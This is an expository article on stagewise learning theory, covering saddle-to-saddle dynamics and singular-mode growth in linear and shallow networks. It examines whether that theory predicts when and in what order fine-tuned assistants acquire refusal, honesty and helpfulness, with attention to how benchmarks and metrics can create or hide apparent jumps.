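# Stagewise learning theory and the order in which fine-tuned behaviours emerge

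## What staged learning means and how assistants are fine-tuned

In staged learning, a neural network's error stays almost level for a while, drops quickly as the network learns a new component of its task, and then levels off again. For some simplified networks, researchers can calculate the order in which the components are learned and how long each plateau lasts. Chat assistants go through messier training, in which they learn to refuse dangerous requests, answer more or less honestly and be useful. It is an open question whether the theory for simplified networks predicts when, and in what order, an assistant acquires those behaviours.

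### Loss, plateaus and singular modes

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable weights. Training it requires a loss, a single number for how badly the network does on its data. For a language model the usual loss is the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the next token (a word or fragment of a word) in real text. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps,

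$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \nabla L(w_t),$$

where $w_t$ is the list of weights at step $t$, the gradient $\nabla L$ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. A plot of $L$ against $t$ is a loss curve.

A plateau is a stretch of training during which the loss hardly changes. One cause is a nearby saddle point, a setting of the weights where the gradient is zero but some direction still lowers the loss. Weights close to a saddle move away from it slowly at first and then faster. Training that passes from one saddle to the next follows saddle-to-saddle dynamics. Linear networks show these dynamics in a form that theorists can solve. A flat loss curve is weak evidence of a saddle, because the learning rate may be too low, or improvements on some examples may cancel out worse results on others.

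Most of a network's weights sit in matrices, and the theory describes what such a matrix has learned through its singular value decomposition. Any matrix is a sum of singular modes. Each mode has an input direction, an output direction and a strength, the singular value. Take

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\2&1\end{pmatrix} = 3\cdot\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix} + 1\cdot\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}-1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

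$M$ maps the input (1, 1) to (3, 3), which points in the same direction and is three times as long. It maps (1, −1) to (−1, 1), which has the same length but points in the opposite direction. So $M$ has two modes, of strengths 3 and 1.

The rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values, which is two here. Rank is a crude measure because a singular value of 0.0001 adds as much to it as a singular value of 3. Effective rank is a continuous substitute. A common version divides the singular values by their sum, takes the entropy of the resulting shares and exponentiates it. For shares of 3/4 and 1/4, this gives about 1.75. If training built $M$ by incremental rank growth, the learned matrix would first approach the matrix whose four entries are all 1.5, and only later acquire the weaker mode that corrects them.

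### From pretrained model to assistant

Developers first pretrain an assistant to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues with the same kind of loss on example prompts and answers. Preference optimization then trains the model on judgments of which of two answers is better. Many developers now add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer, for instance by running a unit test. Verma (2026) writes in *What Broke & Why*, a handbook on this last kind of training, that SFT teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste and verifiable rewards teach judgment.

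*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a well-documented family of open models, released with its data and intermediate checkpoints (saved copies of the model). The 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 47 days to pretrain, including two shorter follow-up phases, and about 9 days to post-train. Much of the post-training time was spent repeating stages with different settings. Post-training started with SFT, followed by direct preference optimization (DPO) and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Other recipes use a different middle stage. *Rufus-Air* (2026), for example, replaces DPO with reinforcement learning against a learned reward model, so the model trains on its own fresh answers instead of a fixed set of answer pairs.

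The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has two steps after SFT. Developers fit a reward model to human choices between answers, then train the language model to earn high reward without straying far from the SFT model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a single loss can do both jobs. They assumed that the probability of a person preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two rewards, passed through a logistic function (the Bradley-Terry model). The best policy under the RLHF objective has a known form, and solving it backwards expresses the reward through the policy's own probabilities, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. That term cancels when one subtracts the two rewards, which leaves

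$$\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb E\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)]\big)\Big], \qquad h(y) = \log\dfrac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, with weights $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference, normally the SFT model. The log-ratio $h(y)$ is positive when training has made answer $y$ more probable than it was under the reference, and negative when less probable. $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, $\mathbb E$ is the average over the training pairs, and $\beta$ is a positive constant that sets how strongly the objective penalises departures from the reference. At the first step the two models are identical, so both log-ratios are zero and every pair has a loss of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the gap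 between the log-ratios has to reach 10 before a pair's loss falls to 0.31. The gradient of this loss also changes during training, which bears on the order in which behaviours emerge.

Fine-tuning can update every weight, but a cheaper method is common in research. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze each pretrained matrix $W_0$, of size $d \times k$, and train only an addition to it:

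$$W = W_0 + BA.$$

$B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, with $r$ far smaller than $d$ or $k$. A constant factor $\alpha/r$ scales the product. $A$ starts with random entries and $B$ with zeros, so $BA = 0$ and training begins exactly at the pretrained model. Hu and colleagues hypothesised that the change a task requires has low "intrinsic rank", and reported that on GPT-3 an $r$ of one or two could suffice where the full rank was 12,288. Having so few singular modes makes them easier to study, but the update cannot have more than $r$ modes on any dataset, so a low-rank update in a LoRA run is partly an effect of the method.

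### Three claims that need separate evidence

People who say that an assistant learns its behaviours in stages may mean any of three things. The first is abruptness, which means that a behaviour goes from rare to common within a small fraction of training. The second is fixed order, which means that behaviours emerge in the same order (refusal before honesty, for example) even if the random seed changes or the data is shuffled. The third is that behaviours arrive one singular mode at a time, which means that the change to the weight matrices gains significant modes one after another, and each new mode brings a behaviour with it.

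None of these implies another. Suppose refusal approaches its final level as $1-e^{-t/100}$ and honesty as $1-e^{-t/300}$, where $t$ is the number of training steps. Refusal is then halfway there at step 69 and honesty at step 208 in every run, but neither curve has a jump. Two behaviours could also each appear within ten steps, in an order that depends on how the data was shuffled.

The weights are just as loosely tied to the other two. A behaviour that depends on twenty modes will develop gradually even if the modes are learned strictly one after another. If one mode serves both refusal and honesty, the two behaviours emerge together and have no order. Modes of nearly equal strength may be learned in a different order from run to run. An abrupt change in behaviour may also come from many modes growing at once.

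A stable order can also have causes unrelated to singular values. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) point out in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* that a concept that builds on another has to appear at a different time. The order can also come from the developers' training schedule. In the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model, the safety score was 64.8 after SFT, 65.3 after DPO and 68.8 after reinforcement learning, then 83.6 once the team had extended reinforcement learning from 750 to 2,300 steps. The score on AlpacaEval 2, an automated test of chat quality, rose from 69.1 after SFT to 78.6 after DPO, then fell to 74.2 after the initial reinforcement learning and 69.1 after the extension. Ettinger and colleagues chose the sequence of stages and the data in each, so four scores per test from one such sequence cannot show whether chat quality improved before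 safety because of how models learn or because of the schedule.

### How researchers measure refusal, honesty and helpfulness

Measuring refusal takes at least two numbers. The refusal rate on harmful prompts should be high, and the over-refusal rate, the share of harmless prompts that the model declines, should be low. XSTest, a common test set, has 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones and 200 unsafe prompts. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured over-refusal and harmful compliance, the share of toxic prompts that draw unsafe content, across 21 open models. The two rates were almost uncorrelated ($r = -0.032$). On one benchmark, Llama-3-8B had an over-refusal rate of 11.12% and a harmful compliance rate of 0.30%, while DeepSeek-R1-7B had rates of 0.26% and 29.71%. Airavata, a model for Indian languages, did badly on both, at 40.70% and 11.70%.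 A rising refusal curve therefore does not show that a model has become safer, or even that it has learned to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

A model that does not refuse a request has not necessarily complied with it, so *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) scores refusal and harm as separate labels. Methods for detecting refusals also vary. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) compares the opening of each answer with stock refusal phrases and counts a refusal when the similarity exceeds 0.6, while *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses a language model to sort answers into direct answers, direct refusals and indirect refusals. Under the first method, a model that moves from blunt refusals to evasive ones could appear to have stopped refusing.

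Honesty is harder to measure. Truthfulness tests ask factual questions, often ones with a popular wrong answer. Sycophancy tests check whether the model shifts its answer towards an opinion the user has expressed. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, argue that many honesty tests actually measure accuracy, since a model that states a falsehood it believes is mistaken, not lying. Their benchmark, which has over 1,500 examples, elicits what the model believes and then checks whether it contradicts that belief when a prompt gives it a reason to lie. Larger models scored higher on accuracy but no higher on honesty. A truthfulness score that rises during fine-tuning may therefore reflect better recall of facts.

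The standard measure of helpfulness is the win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge, usually another language model, prefers the model's answer to a reference answer. Ettinger and colleagues put AlpacaEval among their high-variance tests, with a standard deviation of about 1.2 points between repeated runs, so a one-point rise between neighbouring checkpoints is little evidence of improvement.

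### Jumps that come from the metric

The dispute over whether sudden changes are real began with model size, not training time. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it. A year later, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that much of the suddenness came from how answers were scored. Suppose an answer counts as correct only if all $L$ of its tokens are right, and each token is independently right with probability $p$. The answer is then correct with probability $p^L$. For ten tokens, as $p$ rises smoothly from 0.5 to 0.95, this probability rises from 0.001 to 0.60. Most of the increase comes after $p = 0.8$, where the probability is still only 0.11.

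Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that assuming independence is a simplification, but the predictions held up. On arithmetic tasks, GPT-3 models' sudden jumps in performance became smooth curves when the score gave credit for partly correct answers. On larger test sets, small models that had appeared to have zero accuracy scored above chance. In a hand-annotated collection of claimed emergent abilities, more than 92% appeared under two metrics, exact string match and an all-or-nothing multiple-choice grade.

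For refusal, thresholds matter more than long strings. Under greedy decoding the model always emits its most probable next token, and whether it refuses depends largely on the first few words. If we treat the choice as a single contest between refusing and complying, with log-odds $z$ of refusing, the answer flips when $z$ crosses zero, however slowly $z$ has been moving. Suppose training raises $z$ by 0.1 per checkpoint on every prompt. If the prompts start out spread evenly between −5 and 0, the refusal rate climbs by two percentage points per checkpoint for fifty checkpoints, although each prompt flips in a single step. If they all start between −2.6 and −2.4, the rate stays at zero for about two dozen checkpoints and then rises to 100% within about two. The model changes in the same way in both cases, but the refusal rate jumps in the second because the test prompts have similar starting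 log-odds.

Averages can also hide real jumps. Kangaslahti and colleagues showed that many sharp drops in loss at different times add up to a smooth curve. They split the loss by training example and by direction of movement in weight space. In a small model learning to add three-digit numbers, grouping examples by their ordinary loss curves identified only digit positions, while the finer split also identified the skill of carrying.

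Some jumps in performance remain even with better metrics. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that performance on two multiple-choice exams began to rise at a particular level of pretraining loss, on continuous scores as well as on accuracy. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) re-randomised the last layers of a small pretrained model 80 times and trained each copy further on the same mixture of news text and exam questions. Some copies learned the multiple-choice format and some did not, and the clear gap between the two groups persisted when they measured loss instead of accuracy. The mean over many runs can still change smoothly, because the share of runs that succeed changes gradually. The mirage argument is therefore a reason to check the metric, but it does not show that every jump is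 an artefact. A single run is also poor evidence about when a behaviour must appear, however finely it is measured.

Alignment research is more vulnerable to these problems than arithmetic because it has no agreed continuous score, as Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Emergent Mirage*. Following earlier work, they count an answer as misaligned if a language-model judge gives it less than 30 out of 100 for alignment and more than 50 for coherence, so a small drop in alignment score, from 31 to 29, can look like a qualitative change. Researchers can avoid hand-picked scores by comparing the model's whole distribution of outputs before and after each point in training, as Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024) did with public pretraining checkpoints in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*. The timing of the changes they found depended on the prompt,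 and several of the sharpest peaks came from single checkpoints where the outputs changed severely and then immediately returned to roughly what they had been.

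## Why linear networks learn one singular mode at a time

In a linear network, the steps in the loss curve follow from the training equations, so they cannot be an artefact of how someone scored the answers. A linear network lacks the nonlinear functions that ordinary networks apply between layers. With two layers of weights it computes

$$\hat y = W_2 W_1 x,$$

where $W_1$ maps the input $x$ to a hidden layer and $W_2$ maps the hidden layer to the output. A single matrix could do the same job, since the product of two matrices is a matrix. The second layer adds nothing to what the network can represent, but it changes how the network learns. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the training equations for this network, and much of the later theory of staged learning starts from their solution.

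### The equation for one mode

Suppose that the loss is half the mean squared error and that the inputs are white, meaning that their components are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Everything the network can learn from the data then sits in one matrix, $C = \mathbb E[y x^\top]$, which records how strongly each output goes with each input. Apart from a constant, the loss is

$$L = \tfrac12 \lVert W_2 W_1 - C\rVert^2,$$

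where the double bars with the square stand for the sum of the squared entries. Now let the learning rate shrink towards zero, so that gradient descent becomes a smooth motion (gradient flow), and measure time $t$ as the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. The weights obey

$$\frac{dW_1}{dt} = W_2^\top (C - W_2W_1), \qquad \frac{dW_2}{dt} = (C - W_2W_1)\,W_1^\top .$$

In general these equations are hard to solve, because every weight affects every other. They come apart under one further assumption. Write $C$ as a sum of singular modes, $C = \sum_i s_i\, p_i q_i^\top$, with input directions $q_i$, output directions $p_i$ and strengths $s_i$. Suppose that the starting weights line up with these modes: each input direction $q_i$ feeds a hidden direction of its own with weight $a_i$, and that hidden direction feeds $p_i$ with weight $b_i$. The network's matrix is then $W_2W_1 =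 \sum_i a_i b_i\, p_i q_i^\top$, and substituting this into the equations gives two short ones for each mode, with no terms from any other mode:

$$\frac{da}{dt} = b\,(s - ab), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = a\,(s - ab).$$

Each layer's weight sets how fast the other layer's weight changes, which Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025) call dynamical feedback in *Position*. Both weights change slowly while they are small, and growth in either one speeds up the other.

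It also follows that $a^2 - b^2$ never changes. If the two layers start balanced, with $a = b$, they stay balanced, and the overall strength of the mode, $u = ab$, obeys

$$\frac{du}{dt} = 2u\,(s-u).$$

Growth is slow near zero because of the factor $u$, and slow again near the target because of the factor $s-u$. To solve the equation, move everything containing $u$ to one side and use $\frac{1}{u(s-u)} = \frac1s\big(\frac1u + \frac1{s-u}\big)$. Integrating from a starting strength $u_0$ to a later strength $u_f$ gives the time that the journey takes,

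$$t = \frac{1}{2s}\,\ln\frac{u_f\,(s-u_0)}{u_0\,(s-u_f)},$$

and solving for the strength gives an S-shaped curve,

$$u(t) = \frac{s}{1 + (s/u_0 - 1)\,e^{-2st}} .$$

A mode reaches half its final strength at about $\ln(s/u_0)/(2s)$. The logarithm varies little from mode to mode, so the time is roughly inversely proportional to $s$, and the network learns the strongest modes first.

A network with only one weight matrix learns all its modes at once, without plateaus. The strength of each mode obeys $du/dt = s - u$, so every mode that starts from zero grows fastest at the beginning and reaches half its final strength at $t = \ln 2 \approx 0.69$, whatever its $s$. A two-layer network can represent the same functions if its hidden layer is wide enough, so its stages come from multiplying one layer by another.

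### Two modes worked through

The matrix $M$ from the previous section has modes of strengths 3 and 1. When $M$ is the target and both modes start at $u_0 = 0.000001$, the strong mode reaches half strength at $t = 2.49$ and the weak one at $t = 6.91$.

| Time $t$ | Strong mode (target 3) | Weak mode (target 1) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.000007 | 5.00 |
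| 2 | 0.15 | 0.00005 | 4.55 |
| 2.5 | 1.56 | 0.0001 | 1.53 |
| 3 | 2.87 | 0.0004 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 0.003 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 3.00 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 0.14 | 0.37 |
| 7 | 3.00 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 3.00 | 0.90 | 0.01 |

The loss stays at 5 until nearly $t = 2$, drops to about 0.5, stays there until about $t = 5$, and then falls to zero.

A mode takes $\ln(81)/(2s)$ to climb from 10% to 90% of its final strength, which is 0.73 for the strong mode and 2.20 for the weak one. Before that, the strong mode takes 2.12 to reach 10%, and the weak one takes 5.81. The rise is short compared with the wait, but still more than a third as long, so "jump" overstates how sudden it is even in the exactly solved case.

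While $u$ is tiny, the equation is almost $du/dt = 2su$, so $u$ grows exponentially and the wait increases with $\ln(1/u_0)$. Each tenfold cut in the starting strength adds $\ln(10)/(2s)$ to the wait, or 0.38 for the strong mode and 1.15 for the weak one, but doesn't change the duration of the rise. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) showed in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* that the rise becomes a vanishing fraction of the total learning time as the starting strength goes to zero. The fraction shrinks slowly, though. With a starting strength of $10^{-12}$, a million times smaller than in the table, the weak mode waits 12.7 units of time and still takes 2.20 to rise.

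### Why each plateau is a saddle point

The loss for one mode is $\tfrac12(s-ab)^2$. Both of its partial derivatives are zero at $a=b=0$, so gradient descent started exactly there would never move. The loss falls to $\tfrac12(s-\varepsilon^2)^2$ if $a$ and $b$ both increase to a small value $\varepsilon$, and rises to $\tfrac12(s+\varepsilon^2)^2$ if one increases to $\varepsilon$ and the other decreases to $-\varepsilon$. The origin is therefore a saddle point.

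The whole network's gradient is zero wherever each mode is either completely learned or completely absent. The matrix $M$ gives four such combinations: neither mode, the strong one alone, the weak one alone, and both. Only the last is a minimum. More generally, linear networks of this kind have no local minima besides the global ones, as Saxe and colleagues note from earlier work. So if the weights have almost stopped moving while the loss is still above its minimum, the weights must be near a saddle.

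Training from a tiny, equal start goes from the saddle with neither mode to the saddle with only the strong mode, and then to both modes, skipping the saddle with only the weak mode. After learning $k$ modes, the network reaches a plateau where its matrix is approximately the sum of the $k$ strongest modes of $C$, called a truncated singular value decomposition. On the middle plateau of the example, this is the all-1.5 matrix from the previous section. No matrix of rank $k$ is closer to $C$ in squared error than this sum, so between jumps the network is nearly as good as a network of that rank can be. If the hidden layer has only $k$ units, training ends there.

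### How the data set the order

The order depends only on the data, as long as the modes start at similar strengths. A 2018 paper by Saxe and colleagues used this result to model how children learn broad categories before narrow ones. One of its small datasets has four items (canary, salmon, oak and rose) and seven properties. All four items share one property, the two animals share another, the two plants share a third, and each item has one of its own, such as the canary's ability to fly. The singular values of this dataset are in the ratio $\sqrt7 : \sqrt3 : 1 : 1$. The network first learns what all four items have in common, then separates animals from plants, and finally tells the canary from the salmon and the oak from the rose. It learns the broad distinction before the narrow ones because the broad one accounts for more of the data.

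The network's answer to a single question can get worse during training even as the total loss keeps falling. Of the four items, only the canary can fly. After learning the first mode, the network predicts flying equally for all four, at a quarter of the canary's final value. The second mode separates animals from plants, which raises the prediction to half the final value for the canary and salmon and lowers it to zero for the plants. The salmon's prediction returns to zero only when the network learns the mode that separates canary from salmon. Saxe and colleagues call such errors illusory correlations and proved that the one-layer network never produces them.

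If a model developed a broad mode (such as "this mentions weapons") before the narrower one that corrects it, it could refuse more and more harmless requests for a while and then stop refusing them, with no change in the data or the objective. The mathematics allows this, but whether it happens in language models is an empirical question.

### Silent alignment

The derivation assumed that the weights start out lined up with the modes of $C$, but real networks start from random weights, which aren't lined up this way. In 2013, Saxe and colleagues checked whether the predictions still hold by simulating a network with 32 inputs, each paired with 1,000 features, from small random weights. The mode strengths followed the predicted curves closely, with some delay because the modes at first compete for the same hidden units.

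Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026), in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, explain exactly how this alignment happens. They start one layer at zero and the other at a set of random perpendicular directions, with the overall scale of the starting weights set by $\rho$. While the weights are tiny, the training equations are nearly linear, and the part of the network's matrix that lies along each mode of $C$ grows exponentially at its own rate. The scale $\rho$ multiplies all of these parts equally, so it doesn't affect their proportions. The singular directions of the network's matrix therefore turn towards those of $C$ within a time that does not depend on $\rho$, while the singular values and the loss barely change. The singular values become large only later, at times proportional to $\ln(1/\rho)$.

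Up to a constant factor, the squared misalignment of the $k$ strongest directions shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-2(s_k - s_{k+1})t}$. For the matrix $M$, the gap between the strengths is 2, so the bound falls by a factor of about 55 by $t=1$, when the strong mode in the table is still at 0.0004. By then, the direction the network will learn first is largely fixed, but the loss has not visibly changed. A flat loss curve is therefore poor evidence that the weights are not changing, and measuring the weights could in principle reveal a coming change before any test of behaviour does.

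After alignment, the second phase follows the mode equation. At time $t = c\,\ln(1/\rho)$, the network's matrix contains the modes of $C$ with singular values above $1/(2c)$ and almost nothing of the others. As $c$ grows, this threshold falls, and the loss drops by a step each time the threshold passes a singular value.

The steps disappear when there are very many modes. Martin and colleagues let the input, hidden and output layers and the number of modes in the target all grow in proportion, so that the singular values fill a continuous range. The threshold then moves smoothly down that range, and the loss falls smoothly with it. The network still learns stronger modes before weaker ones, but without plateaus between them. The guarantee on alignment is also weaker when the singular values near a cut-off are close together, because the guaranteed rate at which the directions above the cut-off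 separate from those below it drops from exponential to $1/t$.

Even an exactly solved model can therefore learn modes in order without abrupt transitions. Weight matrices in large language models have thousands of singular values, so a smooth loss curve is not evidence for or against mode-by-mode learning.

### Matrix factorization and diagonal networks

The loss $\tfrac12\lVert W_2W_1 - C\rVert^2$ is also the loss of matrix factorization, which approximates a given matrix by a product of two others. Researchers in that field call the same pattern greedy low-rank learning. Starting near zero, gradient descent first builds the best rank-one approximation, then the best rank-two approximation, and so on until training ends or the rank reaches the number of hidden units. Stopping early therefore limits the rank. Martin and colleagues contrast this with ordinary linear regression, where early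 stopping gradually weakens the minor directions. With two layers and very small initial weights, each direction is either almost fully learned or almost absent.

With white inputs, the network only ever adds components, as the word "greedy" suggests. Pesme and Flammarion (2023), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks*, proved that this can fail when the inputs are correlated. Their network predicts a single number, $\sum_i \beta_i x_i$, where each coefficient is a product of two weights, $\beta_i = v_i w_i$. The coefficients play the role that singular modes play in the full matrix case. For squared loss, gradient flow and almost any data, the paper describes the whole trajectory in the limit where the starting scale $\alpha$ goes to zero. With time measured in units of $\ln(1/\alpha)$, the coefficients stay fixed at one saddle, then jump to another, until they reach a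 perfect fit or the best available one.

The jumps depend on a running total, for each coefficient, of the downhill slope of the loss over time. A coefficient stays at zero until its total reaches $+1$ or $-1$, and then it may become positive or negative respectively. The steeper the slope, the sooner the total reaches this limit. If the inputs are nearly uncorrelated and the true coefficients differ enough in size, coefficient $i$ switches on at a time of about $1/|\beta_i|$, largest first, and none switches off. This agrees with the mode equation, in which waiting times are also inversely proportional to strength.

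Correlated inputs can produce a stranger path. In one example of Pesme and Flammarion the true coefficients are $(-0.2,\ 2)$, and training passes through these points:

$$(0,\,0)\ \to\ (0.2,\,0)\ \to\ (0,\,1.6)\ \to\ (-0.2,\,2).$$

The first coefficient initially takes the wrong sign because its input is correlated with the second input and partly substitutes for it. When the second coefficient becomes nonzero, the first returns to zero, and it later becomes nonzero again with the correct sign. It stays at zero in between because its running total has to move from $+1$ to $-1$, and the coefficient must be zero while the total is between those values.

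The same result shows that the next jump depends on the whole history of the running totals as well as on the current saddle. This corrects a common picture of saddle-to-saddle dynamics, in which training leaves each saddle along the direction where the loss curves downward most sharply. Pesme and Flammarion point out that in their setting this rule would reproduce a known procedure for choosing coefficients one by one, which can end at a different solution from the one gradient flow finds.

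Their theorem concerns the limit of vanishing starting weights and doesn't estimate how small they must be. In their experiments, the trajectories approached the predicted one more slowly after each saddle. So at any realistic starting size, each jump should be harder to predict than the one before.

### Which conclusion depends on which assumption

The orderly picture rests on several assumptions, and different parts of it fail when they do.

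Each mode produces its own visible drop in the loss only if the modes have clearly different strengths. If the strengths are 1.1 and 1 instead of 3 and 1, and both modes again start from 0.000001, the first mode rises from 10% to 90% between $t=5.3$ and $t=7.3$ and the second between $t=5.8$ and $t=8.0$, so the loss curve shows one drop instead of two. The order also becomes sensitive to the starting strengths. If chance gives the weaker mode a starting strength ten times that of the stronger one, it reaches half strength at $t=5.8$, before the stronger one does at $t=6.3$. With strengths of 3 and 1, the weaker mode would have to start nearly 7,000 times higher to come first. The theory therefore predicts a reproducible order only for modes whose strengths are far apart.

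The strength of the associations alone fixes the order of learning when the inputs are white, but not when some inputs vary more than others. *How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) solves a case in which the inputs and targets share the same modes, assuming that the output layer is always optimal for the current hidden layer. Each mode still evolves separately, at a rate set by the product of its strength in the inputs and its strength in the targets. The network can therefore learn a weak association before a strong one if the weak one is carried by a highly variable input. If the inputs and targets do not share their modes, the equations no longer separate, and Martin and colleagues note that the order may then depend on the path training takes.

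Without the assumption that the layers are balanced ($a=b$), the equation for a mode is $du/dt = (a^2+b^2)(s-u)$. If $a$ starts large and $b$ near zero, $a$ hardly changes, and $u$ approaches its target at the constant rate $a^2$, as in a one-layer network. If $a$ is also about the same for every mode, all the modes develop together, with no plateaus and no particular order. This is an example of the lazy regime, in which a network behaves like its linear approximation around the starting weights. Gradient flow keeps $a^2-b^2$ constant, so an initial imbalance persists throughout training.

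Squared loss gives every mode a fixed target and keeps the modes from interacting. For other smooth losses, the first departure from near zero still follows the singular values of the gradient at the starting point, because the equations there are nearly linear. After that, the gradient depends on what the network has already learned, and the next plateau need not be a truncated decomposition of anything known in advance. Pesme and Flammarion expect their results to hold for any strictly convex loss with a finite best prediction for each example, but one step of the proof is missing. The conjecture doesn't cover the logistic loss in DPO, because that loss keeps decreasing as the gap between the preferred and rejected answers grows.

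The formulas assume gradient flow, which requires steps so small that even the strongest mode changes little during one pass through the data. Larger steps can make the weights oscillate or lead them to a different solution, and the predicted waiting times are then wrong. Optimizers such as Adam, which rescale the gradient, do not follow these equations.

Two layers. With $D$ layers of weights, all balanced and aligned, Saxe and colleagues found

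$$\frac{du}{dt} = D\,u^{\,2-2/D}\,(s-u),$$

which for $D=2$ is the equation above. For three or more layers the wait grows as a power of $1/u_0$ instead of its logarithm. With three layers and $u_0 = 0.000001$, the two modes of the example would wait roughly 33 and 100 units of time. The order is the same and the jumps are much sharper relative to the waits. This calculation starts from aligned weights, however, and whether deeper networks align before their strengths grow is still unproved in general.

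Tiny starting weights create the plateaus. With $u_0 = 0.01$, the weak mode of the example passes 10% at $t=1.20$, before the strong mode reaches 90% at $t=1.32$, so the strong mode is still learned first but no plateau separates the two. Small random weights also produce the balance and alignment that the derivation needs. In their 2018 paper, Saxe and colleagues warn that the solution does not describe a network that already has substantial knowledge when learning begins, because its layers may hold unequal shares of that knowledge and its modes may be strongly coupled. This warning applies to a language model at the start of fine-tuning.

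## Staged learning in nonlinear networks and its dependence on the optimizer

Pretraining aside, language models differ from the linear networks that theorists have solved because they have nonlinear layers, are dozens of layers deep, and are rarely trained with plain gradient descent. Much of the linear theory carries over to shallow nonlinear networks, but most proofs for deep ones go no further than the first plateau. Changing the optimizer can remove the stages altogether.

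### Complexity counted in units

Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, offer a common account of the staged loss curves of several architectures. They write a layer as a sum over interchangeable units,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{H} \phi(z;\,u_i)\,v_i ,$$

where $z$ is the input to the layer, and $u_i$ and $v_i$ are the incoming and outgoing weights of unit $i$. In an ordinary layer a unit is a hidden neuron. In a convolutional layer, which processes images, it is a kernel, a small filter that slides across the picture. In a transformer, the architecture of language models, it can be an attention head, which brings information from other tokens into the current one. The complexity of a function is then the smallest number of units that can express it. For a linear network this number is the rank, so incremental rank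 growth is one case of a wider pattern. In a ReLU network, whose units pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, each unit adds a kink to an otherwise straight function.

The account rests on two properties of such layers. First, the best solution of a narrow network is also a point of zero gradient in any wider network of the same design. Copying the narrow network into the wide one and giving the spare units zero weights, or splitting one unit into two that share its output, leaves the function unchanged and the gradient at zero. Under mild conditions, this point is a saddle. Second, gradient flow preserves these arrangements. Two units with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical, and the network behaves as if it had one unit fewer. The weight settings that satisfy such a constraint form an invariant manifold, meaning that gradient flow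 that starts on it stays on it. In each stage, training leaves a saddle with $h$ working units, moves close to a manifold with $h+1$, and arrives near a saddle on that manifold.

Both properties hold for any training data and any depth, but they show only that the staged path exists, not that training follows it. To argue that it does, Zhang and colleagues analysed two-layer networks near their saddles. Their analysis is partly heuristic and covers only units whose output is linear or quadratic in $u_i$. For ReLU networks, the evidence comes from simulations.

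They also found that networks with the S-shaped activation function tanh are an exception. These networks begin by growing a single singular mode, because tanh is almost linear near zero. But a tanh network with rank-one weights is not equivalent to a one-unit network, so training has no manifold to follow to the next saddle, and tanh networks probably do not have saddle-to-saddle dynamics in general. Low-rank growth early in training therefore does not establish that later learning will come in stages.

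### Plateaus from the data and plateaus from the starting weights

In the linear case, the plateau comes from the data, because all units grow together along the data's strongest mode. If the weights start at size $\varepsilon$, then when this mode reaches a size of about 1, the rest of the weights have grown only to about $\varepsilon^{\,1-s_2/s_1}$, where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the strengths of the two strongest modes. With $s_1 = 3$, $s_2 = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, that is 0.01.

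In attention, two sets of incoming weights (keys and queries) multiply each other, which makes the output quadratic in $u_i$. Growth near zero then resembles $dv/dt = v^2$, with the solution

$$v(t) = \frac{1}{1/v(0) - t}.$$

If two units start at 0.010 and 0.008, the larger one has reached 1 at $t = 99$, while the smaller one is still at about 0.04. If both had grown exponentially at the same rate, the smaller one would have reached 0.8. In this case, small differences between the starting weights determine which head grows first and how far the others lag behind.

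Zhang and colleagues tested the distinction on linear networks and on linear self-attention, an attention layer without the usual normalisation. Adding hidden units to the linear network hardly changed its loss curve. Adding heads to the attention layer shortened its plateaus, because with more random starting values, the largest and second largest are closer together. When all singular values in the data were equal, the linear network had no plateau after the initial one, while the attention layer's plateaus became shorter but did not disappear.

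The source of the gaps matters for the claim that behaviours emerge in a fixed order. If the gaps come from the data, the timing should repeat across random seeds, but if they come from the starting weights, the length of each plateau should vary with the seed even on identical data. Transformers contain both attention and ordinary layers, so a stable order in one part of the network would not guarantee a stable order in the rest.

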